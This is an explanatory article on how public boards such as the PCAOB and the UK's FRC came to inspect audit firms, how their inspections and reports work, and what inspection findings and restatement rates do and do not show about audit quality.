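# Oversight boards that inspect auditors: what their findings reveal and what they miss

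## Why auditors came to be inspected

An audit oversight board is a public body that inspects the accounting firms that audit companies. The best known is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. More than fifty other jurisdictions now have similar boards. Inspectors select finished audits, read what the auditors recorded, and judge whether the work was good enough to support the conclusion. They do not redo the company's accounts. They also examine the firm's quality control system, which includes training, internal review, and rules on which clients to accept. American accountants ran their own version of these inspections for twenty-five years, and the way they lost that role explains much of how today's boards are designed.

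### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, tests them. The auditor's staff watch stock being counted, write to banks to confirm balances, trace a sample of sales back to the paperwork and challenge management's estimates. The firm then publishes an audit opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. A material misstatement is an error or fraud large enough to affect an investor's decision, and an auditor may let smaller ones pass.

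American companies need an audit when they register to sell new securities and every year after that (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, relies on these audits as heavily as investors do, and lenders and pension funds also read the auditors' opinions. SEC staff cannot meaningfully review the volume of accounts that companies file, the agency conceded in its *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information* (2002), and accountants are the only professionals a company must by law hire before it sells shares to the public.

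Investors and creditors rely on a company's audit, but the company pays for it and can hire a different auditor. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an auditor "owes ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public, whatever the employment contract says. The SEC says the law requires auditors to be "disinterested", meaning that they should favor neither side and have no stake in the outcome beyond getting reliable information to the public. People have long worried about whether auditors can stay disinterested when the company they review is paying them. By the late 1990s this worry had grown because the large audit firms were also selling consulting to the companies they audited, sometimes for more than the audit fee.

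An auditor offers only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, which means a high level of confidence short of certainty. Auditors test samples, many figures in a set of accounts are estimates about the future, and managers who collude to forge documents can deceive a careful auditor. Competent auditors will therefore occasionally approve wrong accounts, so wrong accounts alone do not prove that an audit was bad.

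### Checking the checker

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes the auditor's assurance as essentially a credence good for outside investors. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, such as car repairs or some medical treatment. Investors who rely on a clean audit opinion see only the opinion, and its standard wording is the same whether the auditors were thorough or skimped. The company's later performance tells them little more, because a company can prosper after a careless audit if its accounts happened to be right, and bad luck in business is usually enough to explain a failure. Outsiders learn much about the audit only when a misstatement comes to light, which can take years.

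Lawsuits and damage to reputation discipline auditors, but mostly for failures that have already surfaced. Until then, the people best placed to observe an audit are the managers of the audited company, who would most readily notice its price and inconvenience. A careful firm therefore has trouble proving its care to the people who would value it. Someone with access to the work and no reason to flatter the firm could provide evidence of that care.

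Inspecting auditors is a form of second-order review, which examines a checker's work rather than the thing checked. It differs from a second audit, an appeal or a prosecution. Suppose a retailer reports $40 million of stock, and its auditor gives a clean opinion after observing the count at three of its sixty warehouses. A second audit would send a new team to count the goods and give a new opinion on the accounts. Someone who disliked the opinion, probably the retailer's managers, would bring an appeal, and a higher body would uphold or replace the opinion. A prosecutor would ask whether a named auditor broke the law, and would need evidence fit for a court. A second-order reviewer would not recount the stock, but would read the audit file, the working papers in which the auditors recorded what they tested, what they found and why they concluded as they did. The reviewer would then judge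 whether three warehouses were enough. Even if all the stock is there, the auditor may not have had good grounds for saying so.

Reading a file costs far less than repeating an audit. It may also improve audits whose files are never read, since a firm that cannot predict which files will be selected has some reason to take care over all of them. But investors can see the reviewer's diligence no better than the auditor's, so review moves the problem up a level. It therefore matters a good deal who pays the reviewer, who appoints them, and who might want a favour returned. American accountants had this kind of review in place by the late 1970s, but they had not convincingly answered these questions about the reviewer.

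### Firms reviewing firms

After a run of corporate bribery cases and bankruptcies in the mid-1970s, Congress held hearings on whether to regulate auditors directly. The profession's trade body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), averted direct regulation in 1977 by setting up a voluntary scheme. Firms with listed clients joined its SEC Practice Section and accepted a peer review every three years, in which another accounting firm tested their quality controls and examined a sample of their audits. A Public Oversight Board (POB) of five people with some public standing oversaw the scheme. By 2001 the section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies.

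Peer reviewers came from the same small circle of firms as those they reviewed. In the 2001–2002 round, Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen, KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young, and Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen. Some reviews did find problems. Ernst & Young's report on McGladrey was modified, meaning it stated a reservation, and over the years the peer review committee had made about 137 firms bring in outside consultants for checks such as reading accounts before issue. The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) still credited peer review with improving audits, but the board's White Paper on reform, reprinted in the same volume, records that people had come to regard the process as ineffective and "clubby".

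A more obvious weakness was that the POB was funded by dues from the firms it oversaw. In December 1999 the SEC asked it to examine whether firms were obeying the independence rules, which restrict an auditor's financial ties to clients. In January 2000 an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) found more than 8,000 violations. On 3 May 2000 the Practice Section told the board that it would not pay for the reviews. Melvin Laird, a board member and former Secretary of Defense, called the refusal "the worst incident in my 17 years" on the board. A substitute programme of narrower reviews then stalled for 21 months, and the firms were still withholding documents at the end of that period.

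A 2001 charter gave the POB wider duties but capped its annual budget at $5.2 million. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), by Congress's audit arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reports that the POB traced the idea of a cap to the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms. The POB also told GAO that the cap should not have stopped it from operating, and the cap was 50% above its usual spending. The cap was less of a threat to the board than the power the firms had already shown.

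In 2000, an expert panel proposed that peer reviewers treat the POB, as the public's representative, as their client. The AICPA declined, according to GAO. The reviewing firm therefore continued, in effect, to work for the firm it was reviewing, much as auditors work for the companies they audit, which is the arrangement that makes people doubt auditors.

### Andersen's clean report

In November 2001 Enron, a Houston energy trader audited by Arthur Andersen, announced a restatement, a public correction of four years of audited accounts. Deloitte was then within a week of finishing its three-yearly peer review of Andersen.

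It did not close on schedule. Deloitte decided to do more work, and Andersen asked for more as well. The reviewers added a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which they had not previously selected, and went through the firm's policies and training on the subjects in the restatement, such as special purpose entities (the separate companies through which Enron had kept debts off its books). The POB's staff put about 700 hours into overseeing the review, visited most of the offices concerned and sat in on the final meeting with Andersen's management in December 2001. They agreed with Deloitte's conclusion, an unmodified report. Andersen announced the result at the start of January 2002, a month after Enron had filed for bankruptcy. The review took in 240 audits, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*, from the year ended 31 August 2001.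 (CNN Money (2002) gave that day as the date of the review itself, but it is only the end of the period covered.)

*Andersen audits slated by DTT* (Accountancy Age, 2002) reports that Deloitte found faults in the documentation of some procedures, in communication with clients' audit committees and in the letters in which managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. None of these faults changed the overall verdict.

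The 240 audits did not include Enron's, because the Practice Section's standards normally excluded any audit under litigation from peer review and shareholders had begun to sue. Those cases went to a separate Quality Control Inquiry Committee, which did not meet the people who had done the audit and, by the POB's account, only occasionally looked at their working papers. As a result, the audits with the strongest outward signs of failure had their files examined least. One reason for this caution was that a self-regulatory body, as GAO pointed out, had no legal power to keep its investigative material confidential, so a frank inquiry risked helping the plaintiffs.

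Deloitte's clean report on Andersen's quality controls may have been right on its own terms, even though Andersen got Enron badly wrong. The Public Oversight Board described peer review as a test of whether a firm's controls gave it "reasonable, not absolute" assurance of meeting professional standards, and warned that a favourable opinion gave no assurance about any individual audit. But the auditor gives only reasonable assurance about the accounts, the firm's controls give only reasonable assurance about the auditor, and the peer reviewer gives only an opinion on those controls. After so many qualifications, a clean report gives shareholders so little assurance that even a disaster would barely contradict it.

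Several findings together are stronger evidence against peer review than any single case. According to GAO, the expert panel of 2000 thought the quality control standards were so general that firms with weaker practices could still earn a clean opinion. The SEC pointed out that the next peer review report on the firm with thousands of independence violations mentioned neither the need for better independence controls nor the improvements already under way. The SEC had praised peer review in its annual reports for many years, but from 1999 it deliberately left the praise out.

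In January 2002 the SEC's new chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a replacement for the POB that he had discussed with the profession but not with the board. Three days later the board's members voted to disband, comparing themselves to an auditor who resigns because he can no longer do the work. The board ceased to exist on 1 May.

### What Congress changed

By then few people were defending the old system. GAO told Congress in May 2002 that it was "broken" and that only a body created by statute would be adequate. The SEC preferred a private-sector body under its own rules and published a detailed plan on 5 July, but Congress acted before the plan took effect. President Bush signed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* on 30 July. Its first title sets up the PCAOB, which the U.S. Code, under *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility*, describes as a nonprofit corporation charged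 with protecting investors and furthering the public interest in "informative, accurate, and independent audit reports". The SEC appoints the board's members and supervises the board.

The Act gave the new board four functions, and each replaced something the profession had run for itself.

| Function | Before 2002 | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Firms joined a section of their trade body | A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit a listed company |
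| Inspection | Another firm reviewed each member every three years | PCAOB staff inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years |
| Standard-setting | An AICPA board, with most seats held by practising auditors | The PCAOB sets the standards for audits of listed companies, subject to SEC approval |
| Discipline | Expulsion from the AICPA at most, which left an accountant free to practise before the SEC | The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, and bar them from auditing listed companies |

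Fees on listed companies and, since 2010, on brokers and dealers fund the board, so audit firms can no longer cut off its money. Only two of the five members may be certified public accountants. Several of these features, including the 100-client threshold and the fees on companies, follow the White Paper that the POB wrote as it was shutting down.

Inspections began in 2003 with limited reviews of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the four largest firms left after Andersen's collapse and now known as the Big Four. Full inspections followed in 2004. It was unclear at the time whether they would work better than peer review, in which the reviewers were partners at rival firms with current experience of audit work. Gipper and colleagues note that auditing involves a trade-off between independence and expertise, and that public regulators have their own weaknesses, including limited resources and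 capture by the industry they regulate.

### Counterparts elsewhere

Other countries moved quickly, partly because they had seen the same scandals and partly because the Act also applied to foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Canada's securities regulators, its banking supervisor and its accountants' institute set up the Canadian Public Accountability Board in April 2003. The board works by contract, so a firm must sign a participation agreement with it before auditing a listed company. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council, already responsible for accounting standards, took on inspections of major audits from 2004.

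Some countries kept peer review and added a public body to oversee it. Japan's Certified Public Accountants and Auditing Oversight Board, created in 2004 within the Financial Services Agency, examines the quality reviews carried out by the accountants' own institute and inspects firms itself when it sees a need. In Germany, a commission of non-practitioners began supervising the auditors' professional chamber in 2005. In 2016 Germany moved the inspection of auditors of listed companies and other public-interest entities to a state office, the Auditor Oversight Body. A 2006 European Union directive had already required every member state to have a public oversight system controlled by people from outside the profession.

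Eighteen of these regulators founded the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) in Paris in 2006. It now has more than fifty members and a secretariat in Tokyo. IFIAR does not inspect auditors itself, but its members compare methods and pool their inspection results in a yearly survey. They also hold joint discussions with the largest audit networks, whose national firms each answer to a different regulator.

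## How an inspection works, from selection to published report

In 2025 PCAOB inspectors examined 64 audits by Deloitte & Touche, the US member of the Deloitte network. They concluded that in three of them the firm had issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it (PCAOB, *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP*, 2026). This inspection is a useful example because the board follows much the same steps at every firm.

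### Choosing the firms and the audits

Only six firms (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) are above the 100-client threshold for yearly inspection, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Smaller firms are on the three-year cycle. The PCAOB's binding rules, *Section 4. Inspections*, also cover firms that sign no opinions on listed companies but do a substantial part of the work behind another firm's opinion. The PCAOB must inspect at least 5% of these firms each year. The board can also order a special inspection at any time, on its own initiative or at the SEC's request.

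Inspectors usually review a firm's most recent audits. A PCAOB staff timetable schedules reviews of audits for the year to December 2024 between April and August 2025. By then, the companies have published their accounts and investors have been relying on the auditors' opinions for weeks or months.

The inspection team chooses which audits to review, and the firm cannot limit or influence the choice. At Deloitte the inspectors picked 48 of the 64 audits for their risk and 12 at random. A "target team", which follows current risks and emerging topics, took the remaining four. Its topics in 2025 included audit work that firms had passed to offshore service centres.

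To assess risk, inspectors look for companies whose accounts seem more likely than most to contain a material misstatement, perhaps because they include figures that are hard to audit. They also consider the audit firm's record. The *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), published by the audit industry's own Center for Audit Quality, lists earlier inspection results, the findings of the firm's internal reviews and the inspection history of individual partners. A partner whose last inspection went badly is presumably more likely to face another.

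The random picks are meant to make selection harder to predict, but there are few of them. Deloitte's figures on its independence breaches imply that it performs about 2,200 audits a year of the kind the PCAOB oversees. If each had an equal chance of being picked at random, that chance would be about one in 200.

Inspectors also read only part of each audit file. They choose areas that are complex, that matter most to the company's accounts or where auditors keep making mistakes, and sometimes they add an area that the firm would not expect. At Deloitte they looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 audits, inventory in 22, and goodwill and other intangible assets in 15. Because so much of the selection targets likely problems, the board warns against treating the results as representative of the firm's work.

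### From the file to the comment form

For each chosen area, inspectors read the working papers and interview the people who did the audit. The rules require the firm to hand over any record it holds, let the inspectors copy it, and answer their questions. Inspectors cannot directly examine the audited company's books or question its managers, so they work from what the auditors kept and what the company has published. An auditor who ran a test but kept no record of it may have trouble convincing inspectors that it was done.

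According to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures, when something appears to be missing, inspectors first raise it with the firm, whose staff may point them to other papers. If the inspectors still see a problem, they describe it on a comment form, and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in the report. Inspectors can also pass a case to the board's enforcement division or to the SEC, but a finding in an inspection report is not a ruling that anyone broke the law.

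A firm that accepts the criticism can act on it before the report is published. It may do the missing tests, tell the company that its accounts need correcting, or take steps to stop investors relying on the old opinion. A report can therefore include a deficiency that the firm has already corrected. Inspectors check some of this corrective work.

### Draft, reply and review

The firm receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to respond. The board may then adopt the draft, revise it, or continue the inspection before deciding. The board attaches the firm's response to the final report, leaving out anything the firm has properly claimed as confidential, and sends the report to the SEC and state regulators.

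Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, a firm that still objects can ask the SEC for a review if it disputed the same items at the draft stage. It has 30 days to ask, and the SEC may decline. If the SEC agrees, it considers whether the board's finding was "arbitrary and capricious", which is much harder for a firm to show than that the finding was mistaken. Unless the SEC orders otherwise, the board publishes a redacted version of the report in the meantime. The exchanges over drafts and appeals are confidential, so outsiders may suspect that firms have persuaded the regulators to drop findings.

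Deloitte's report is dated 21 May 2026, and the PCAOB (2026) posted it on 13 August with the reports on the other five firms it inspects annually. That was nearly twenty months after year-end for a company whose financial year ended in December 2024. The board released the previous round more quickly, at the end of March 2025.

### The parts of a report

An inspection report has a public Part I, in three sections, and a Part II that starts out confidential.

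| Part | Contents | Deloitte's 2025 inspection |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm issued its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence | 3 of the 64 audits |
| I.B | Other breaches of auditing standards or board rules | Six kinds of lapse, including missing communications with the audit committee in 3 of 61 audits and a form filed late |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules | 10 cases at eight companies of services that the audit committee had not approved in advance, 2 audits with overdue fees, and 110 cases that Deloitte reported itself |
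| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | Confidential, if there are any |

(The audit committee is the group of company directors who oversee the audit.)

Part I.A gets most of the attention because its deficiencies concern the evidence for the auditor's opinion. At many listed companies the auditor gives two opinions, one on the accounts and one on the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Deloitte had to give both in 57 of the 64 Deloitte audits. Inspectors may find that the evidence for either opinion was insufficient.

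The board sorts the Part I.A audits into three classes. The most serious class contains audits where the inspection led the company to correct its accounts, or led the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on the controls. The second contains audits with several deficiencies, and the third contains audits with only one. Deloitte had no audits in the first class, two in the second and one in the third. The board identifies each company only by a letter and an industry, and omits the industry if it would reveal which company it is.

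The independence section depends partly on what the firm chooses to monitor and how well. Of the 110 cases Deloitte reported, 34 concerned investments in audit clients, and 21 of those involved a member of an audit team. Deloitte told the PCAOB that none of its cases had impaired the auditors' objectivity. A firm with better monitoring would probably report more breaches, and the PCAOB cautions readers against comparing these totals between firms.

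### One finding in detail

Issuer B, a materials company, recorded revenue after deducting customer discounts, so any error in the discounts would have carried over into revenue. Deloitte had identified a risk of fraud in revenue. To test one of the discount programmes, its auditors used a report the company had produced. They did not test the report's accuracy or the company's controls for ensuring it.

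Suppose customers had earned $11 million in discounts, but the company's report listed only $8 million. The auditors compare the report with the ledger, find $8 million in both and accept the figure. Revenue is $3 million too high, and the test could not have exposed the error because the company supplied both numbers. The auditors could have traced a sample of discounts to sales records and customer contracts, or tested the company's procedure for ensuring the report was accurate. The PCAOB's standard on audit evidence allows either approach, but Deloitte had taken neither.

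The inspectors objected that Deloitte had relied on a document without checking whether it was reliable, in an area where the firm suspected that someone might have a motive to cheat. They did not establish that Issuer B's revenue was wrong.

The inspectors found another gap in the same audit. Deloitte tested Issuer B's allowance for customers who will never pay by making its own estimate and comparing the two. Auditors often do this, but it works only if their estimate has some basis, and the inspectors concluded that Deloitte had no reasonable basis for the assumptions behind part of its estimate.

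Auditors may examine fewer sales if they have shown that the company's controls over sales work well. Deloitte relied on such controls to justify a smaller sample in its audit of Issuer A, which sells consumer staples. But it had not identified or tested any control over the prices that certain business units used to record revenue. It therefore had no grounds for relying on the controls as much as it did, and its sample for one of the units was too small. The missing test weakened the evidence for Deloitte's opinions on both the controls and the accounts.

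### Part II and the twelve months

Inspectors also examine how the firm runs itself. They may interview its leaders, read partners' personnel files, and look at whether pay and promotion reward good auditing or winning business. They consider how the firm decides which clients are too risky to take on, and how it supervises work by affiliates abroad. They may also inspect an audit that the firm's internal reviewers have already examined and compare results. If the firm's reviewers passed an audit that the PCAOB's inspectors find deficient, the internal review may need attention.

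The inspectors weigh this evidence together with the deficiencies in individual audits. If they conclude that the quality control system does not give reasonable assurance of compliance with professional standards, they put the criticism in Part II. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids the board to publish the criticism if the firm addresses it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. The threat of publication gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem, but investors never learn about criticisms that it resolves in time. They also cannot tell from Part I whether a Part II exists, because the board warns that even a run of deficient audits does not imply a criticism of the system.

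In August 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released staff papers prepared for its Inspections Modernization Council, a group of outside advisers. The board has not endorsed the papers, but they give an unusually frank account of how firms pass or fail remediation. One of them, *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, draws on the cases of 34 firms. Firms that satisfied the board had generally worked out why the problem arose and then made several changes at once, such as mandatory working papers, training with a test at the end, and closer review before the firm issued its opinion. Firms that failed had often repeated an earlier remedy or simply asserted that all was well. At one firm, only two of the seven partners who carried out final independent reviews of audits had attended the training for those reviews.

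When staff judge a firm's remedy, they treat the results of the next inspection only as supporting evidence. A well-designed remedy can pass even if later audits turn out badly, and good results are not enough for a poor remedy to pass. This is partly reasonable, because next year's inspectors will review a small and different set of audits. It also means that a firm can satisfy the board without its audits having visibly improved.

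The firm has a 12-month deadline, but the board has no equivalent. According to the PCAOB's staff slides, the board has taken between four months and three years to decide after the firm's time ran out. In the staff's example, a report dated March 2026 on audits of 2024 accounts gives the firm until March 2027. If the board then took three years, the public would first read the criticism in 2030. Staff have proposed a target of four to nine months.

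Some firms do not fix the problems in time. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published further portions of two older reports because it was not satisfied with the changes made. Under the board's rules, a firm can ask the SEC to review such a decision too, and the board delays publication until the SEC finishes its review, unless the SEC directs otherwise.

### Grades and quality systems in the United Kingdom

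The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) grades each audit it inspects as good, limited improvements required, improvements required, or significant improvements required. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 inspections in the 2025/26 cycle. Inspectors put 79% of the audits in the top two grades and three audits in the bottom one. The PCAOB publishes no equivalent overall grade, so someone comparing two deficient American audits has to read the descriptions of the deficiencies and judge which audit was worse.

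The British selection process is broadly similar. The FRC inspects audits at the twelve largest firms every year and at other firms at least once every three or six years, depending on their clients. It chooses audits based on their importance to the market, their assessed risk and whether the company is in a priority industry. In 2025/26 it also sampled lower-risk audits at the six largest firms to get a fairer picture of their overall work, and found no significant difference in quality between these audits and the others.

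In March 2026, the FRC began giving more weight to each firm's system of quality management, the newer name for a quality control system, though it still inspects individual audits. It reasons that reviewing finished audits is not enough to produce good ones, and that a firm that finds and fixes its own weaknesses will do better work for all its clients. Each firm also has a dedicated supervisor, much of whose work stays private.

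British investors can read about weaknesses in these systems that in the United States would go into Part II, which the law initially keeps from the public. The 2026 review names the six largest firms and lists the areas in which inspectors had findings about each. EY had taken action over severe deficiencies in its whistleblowing procedures and in its handling of rotation rules, which limit how long the same people may audit a company. BDO had findings in four areas and KPMG had none. However, the FRC currently gives the details for the next six firms only to the firms themselves.

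The PCAOB may be moving in the same direction. In June 2026, its chairman, Logothetis, argued in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that inspectors currently infer the state of the whole system from "a non-statistical sample of audits" and do relatively little direct testing of the system. He wants inspections to focus mainly on the system and use individual files to check how it works in practice. A new quality control standard, QC 1000, is part of this plan. The board had earlier postponed the standard to 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *All Inspections Updates*.

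The PCAOB's staff slides outline how such an inspection might work. Inspectors would review 10 to 25 audits in the traditional way at a large firm that the board considered low-risk, and 25 to 60 at a high-risk one. They would choose further audits to examine particular risks or test key controls. A severity scale would replace Parts I.A to I.C, running from "audit failure" through "improvement required" to little or no improvement required, which would make American reports more like British ones. Public reports would include significant weaknesses that fall short of an audit failure, some of which the board does not report today, and leave out minor breaches.

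The PCAOB speech *Confidence in the Capital Markets* supported closer attention to quality control, but expressed hesitation about abandoning the current way of choosing and reviewing audits without first considering whether it has been the most effective part of inspection. That caution seems reasonable, because inspectors can read all of a firm's policies and still not know whether anyone follows them. The Andersen peer review had already shown that a favourable view of a firm's controls can offer little assurance.

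### What regulators elsewhere publish

American reports are more open than most. In IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), regulators in 41 of 52 jurisdictions said they publicly report what they found in individual audits. Of these regulators, 33 do not name the audit firm, 7 name only the firm, and 1 names both the firm and the company it audited.

Regulators are slightly more willing to publish their findings about firms' quality systems. Forty-five issue public reports on these, and 10 identify the results by firm. Sixteen regulators rate individual audit files, but only two publish the ratings. Local law often determines how much a regulator may disclose, so a short public report does not necessarily mean the inspection was lax. Forty-six regulators require firms to report back to them privately on what they have done about the findings.

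An anonymous finding is of limited use to shareholders. Someone who owns shares in an American materials company audited by Deloitte cannot tell from the inspection report whether that company is Issuer B. The company's directors can find out more easily, because according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, nothing in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or the PCAOB's rules prevents an audit firm from discussing its inspection results with a client's audit committee. The committee may have to ask, though, since only five of the regulators that IFIAR surveyed report their findings on quality systems to audit committees or others charged with governance.

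## What a finding of a deficient audit means

Deloitte's audit of Issuer B was deficient, but the company's revenue figure may still have been right. A Part I.A deficiency establishes that the audit lacked enough evidence, but not whether the opinion was wrong or the accounts contained a material misstatement.

An audit opinion can be correct even when the accounts are wrong, because an auditor who finds an error that the managers refuse to fix can report it in the opinion. Managers of listed companies usually correct such errors, so a material misstatement in published accounts nearly always means that the auditor, careful or not, wrongly approved them.

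### Two auditors with the same opinion

*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) discusses a thought experiment that separates good work from a correct result. Auditor A does almost nothing and issues a clean opinion. Auditor B follows every auditing standard, tests the accounts thoroughly and issues the same opinion. The accounts are sound, so both opinions are correct. Someone who judged audits only by whether the opinion was correct would have to rate A and B equally, and might consider A more efficient.

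Most people would object that A would have signed false accounts just as readily. Investors learn nothing new from A's opinion, while B's gives them a reason to trust the accounts. The table shows the possible cases when the auditor gives a clean opinion.

| | Accounts were sound | Accounts were materially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enough evidence | Auditor B: no finding and no restatement | An auditor deceived by forgery: no finding, but a restatement if the error comes to light |
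| Too little evidence | Auditor A: a finding if inspectors open the file, but no restatement | A finding if inspectors open the file, and a restatement if the error comes to light |

Inspectors try to determine whether an audit was deficient. Counting restatements can show whether the audited financial statements were wrong, but only when someone has discovered the error.

Auditor A's luck could last a long time. Suppose that three in every 100 companies would publish materially wrong accounts if nobody checked them. A, who signs everything, would be right 97 times in 100, while auditor B, who catches two of the three errors, would be right 99 times. An investor would need to see the results of many audits to tell A from B, and the errors would have to surface first.

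Doxey and colleagues accept that A is a bad auditor, but they argue that the objection is about accuracy, since A would sooner or later approve wrong accounts. In their view, audit work matters only because it makes opinions reliable over time.

### How few findings lead to corrected accounts

Between 2009 and 2022, PCAOB inspectors reviewed 4,668 audits by the US firms they inspect every year and found 1,451 of them (31%) deficient. Only 37 of the 4,668 led to a "Big R" restatement, the serious kind in which a company tells investors to stop relying on accounts it has already issued. That is about one for every 39 deficient audits. Teitelbaum (2024) reported these figures in *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?*, using an internal analysis by the Center for Audit Quality, the industry body where she works. In 2025 there was one restatement among 312 inspected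 audits, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), although CLS Blue Sky Blog has questioned whether that year's inspections were as strict as earlier ones.

Doxey and colleagues cite a larger count, which a data company compiled from inspection reports. The count includes 4,412 deficient audits and 233 restatements between August 2004 and July 2021, or about one restatement for every 19 deficient audits. They find the number of restatements surprisingly low, since inspectors mostly choose risky audits. They also point to earlier research on the SEC's reviews of company filings. SEC staff had sent questions about 6,702 sets of annual filings, and only 211 restatements seemed connected with those questions. If seriously wrong accounts were common, people who search where they are most likely should find them often.

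This is a reasonable argument, but Teitelbaum overstates it when she writes that inspections confirmed the auditors' opinions 99% of the time. The 99% is the share of inspected audits that did not lead to a major restatement. Inspectors cannot check the company's books, so they cannot confirm its accounts. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspections Procedures* warns readers not to take an inspection report as assurance that the accounts are free of other deficiencies.

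Who looks for an error after a finding also matters. In Bloomberg Tax's *Audit Quality Is More Complex Than One Board's Inspection Data*, an auditor whose own work had drawn a finding explained that a deficiency requires further work to determine its effect. The audit firm does much of this work itself. It has good legal reasons to be thorough, but it would presumably also prefer to find no error.

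Some findings are closer to a misstatement than others. Inspectors may object that an auditor skipped a test, or that the company broke an accounting rule and the auditor let it pass. Teitelbaum cites research on the annually inspected firms in which findings about audit procedures were associated with higher audit fees, and findings about accounting rules with lower ones. She infers that clients see a skipped test as a compliance problem and will pay for the extra work, but think less of an auditor who misapplied the accounting rules. She suggests classifying the two types separately. That would help readers, because the deficiency rate currently combines them.

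### The case for judging audits by accuracy

Doxey and colleagues define audit quality as "the accuracy and reliability with which the audit identifies material misstatements". They treat independence, experience and careful procedures as means to that end. They base part of their argument on what auditors tell the public. Auditing standards call for many procedures, such as brainstorming about fraud and confirming customers' debts, but auditors mention none of these in the audit report. They tell shareholders that they sought reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Regulators could also use an accuracy standard to test their other measures and drop any that turned out to be unrelated to accuracy.

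To find out what the people who hire auditors want, the researchers recruited 17 audit committee members and gave each 12 choices between two imaginary audit teams. The teams differed in six ways, including the accuracy of their last ten opinions, their PCAOB inspection record and how well they communicated. Accuracy had the largest influence, with a coefficient of 0.47 on a six-point scale of preference, compared with 0.29 for the inspection record. When one team was more accurate and the other was better in one other respect, the members chose the more accurate team in 28 of 34 cases.

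Other results from the same experiment support the argument less. Good communication scored 0.39, statistically indistinguishable from the score for accuracy. When the more accurate team was worse on all five other attributes, 12 of the 17 members chose its rival, even though only six of the rival's last ten opinions had been accurate. The sample is also small, although the researchers contacted 240 people. And a real audit committee rarely has a record of a team's accuracy, because most audit teams have few or no known errors.

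The researchers also interviewed 20 audit committee members, and 19 of them thought that audit quality in the United States was high. The other member cited the PCAOB's deficiency rates. Audit committees choose and supervise the auditors, so members who praise audits are partly praising their own work. But they also see much more of an audit than investors can.

The main evidence comes from Doxey and colleagues, who counted how many of 85,394 sets of annual accounts for 2005 to 2022 later needed a Big R restatement. The share was about 8.5% for 2005, below 5% by 2007 and between 1% and 2% for most recent years, averaging 3.1% overall. They compare this with 5%, a common rule of thumb for how often an auditor may acceptably be wrong. Large companies restated less often than small ones. Near the end of the period, the restating companies made up less than 0.5% of total market value.

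They also added up the falls in share prices around restatement announcements. The total in an average year was about 0.025% of the market's value, which they consider economically trivial. They conclude that regulators and academics may be putting too much effort into looking for ways to improve audits.

### Why regulators look at the evidence

Regulators say they deliberately check whether the auditor did what the standards require, rather than whether the accounts contained errors. Those requirements are meant to put an auditor in a position to detect a material misstatement if there is one. Doxey and colleagues quote a statement by IFIAR, the regulators' international forum, that a company's managers are primarily responsible for its accounts. On this view, errors in the accounts are a better measure of the managers than of the auditors. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said in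 October 2024 that it was "too simplistic" to infer high audit quality from a low number of restatements, as Ho reported in *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*.

Several things have to happen before a company restates its accounts. Its draft accounts must contain a material error, the auditor must miss the error, and someone must discover it later and get the company to correct it. The restatement rate is therefore a product:

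*restatement rate = share of drafts with a material error × share of those errors that auditors miss × share of missed errors that later come to light*

Two markets can have the same restatement rate even if auditors catch most material errors in one and none in the other. Suppose that 10% of draft financial statements contain a material error, auditors miss 30% of the errors, and a third of the missed ones come to light. The restatement rate is then 1%. It would also be 1% if only 1% of drafts contained an error, auditors missed every one, and all of them came to light.

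Inspectors are trying to judge detection risk, the chance that an audit misses an error in a company's draft accounts. Doxey and colleagues object that outsiders cannot say how low this risk ought to be, because they do not know how likely each company's draft was to be wrong. An auditor can reasonably do less at a company with simple accounts and strong controls. Doxey and colleagues would rather estimate the share of published accounts that are wrong across the whole market, which combines the chance that a draft is wrong with the chance that the auditor misses the error. To estimate this from restatements, however, they need nearly all wrong accounts to be restated.

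Restatements also don't show whether the auditor's second opinion, on internal controls, was right. A company's controls can be weak for years without an error getting into the accounts. If the auditor wrongly approves those controls, there is nothing to restate.

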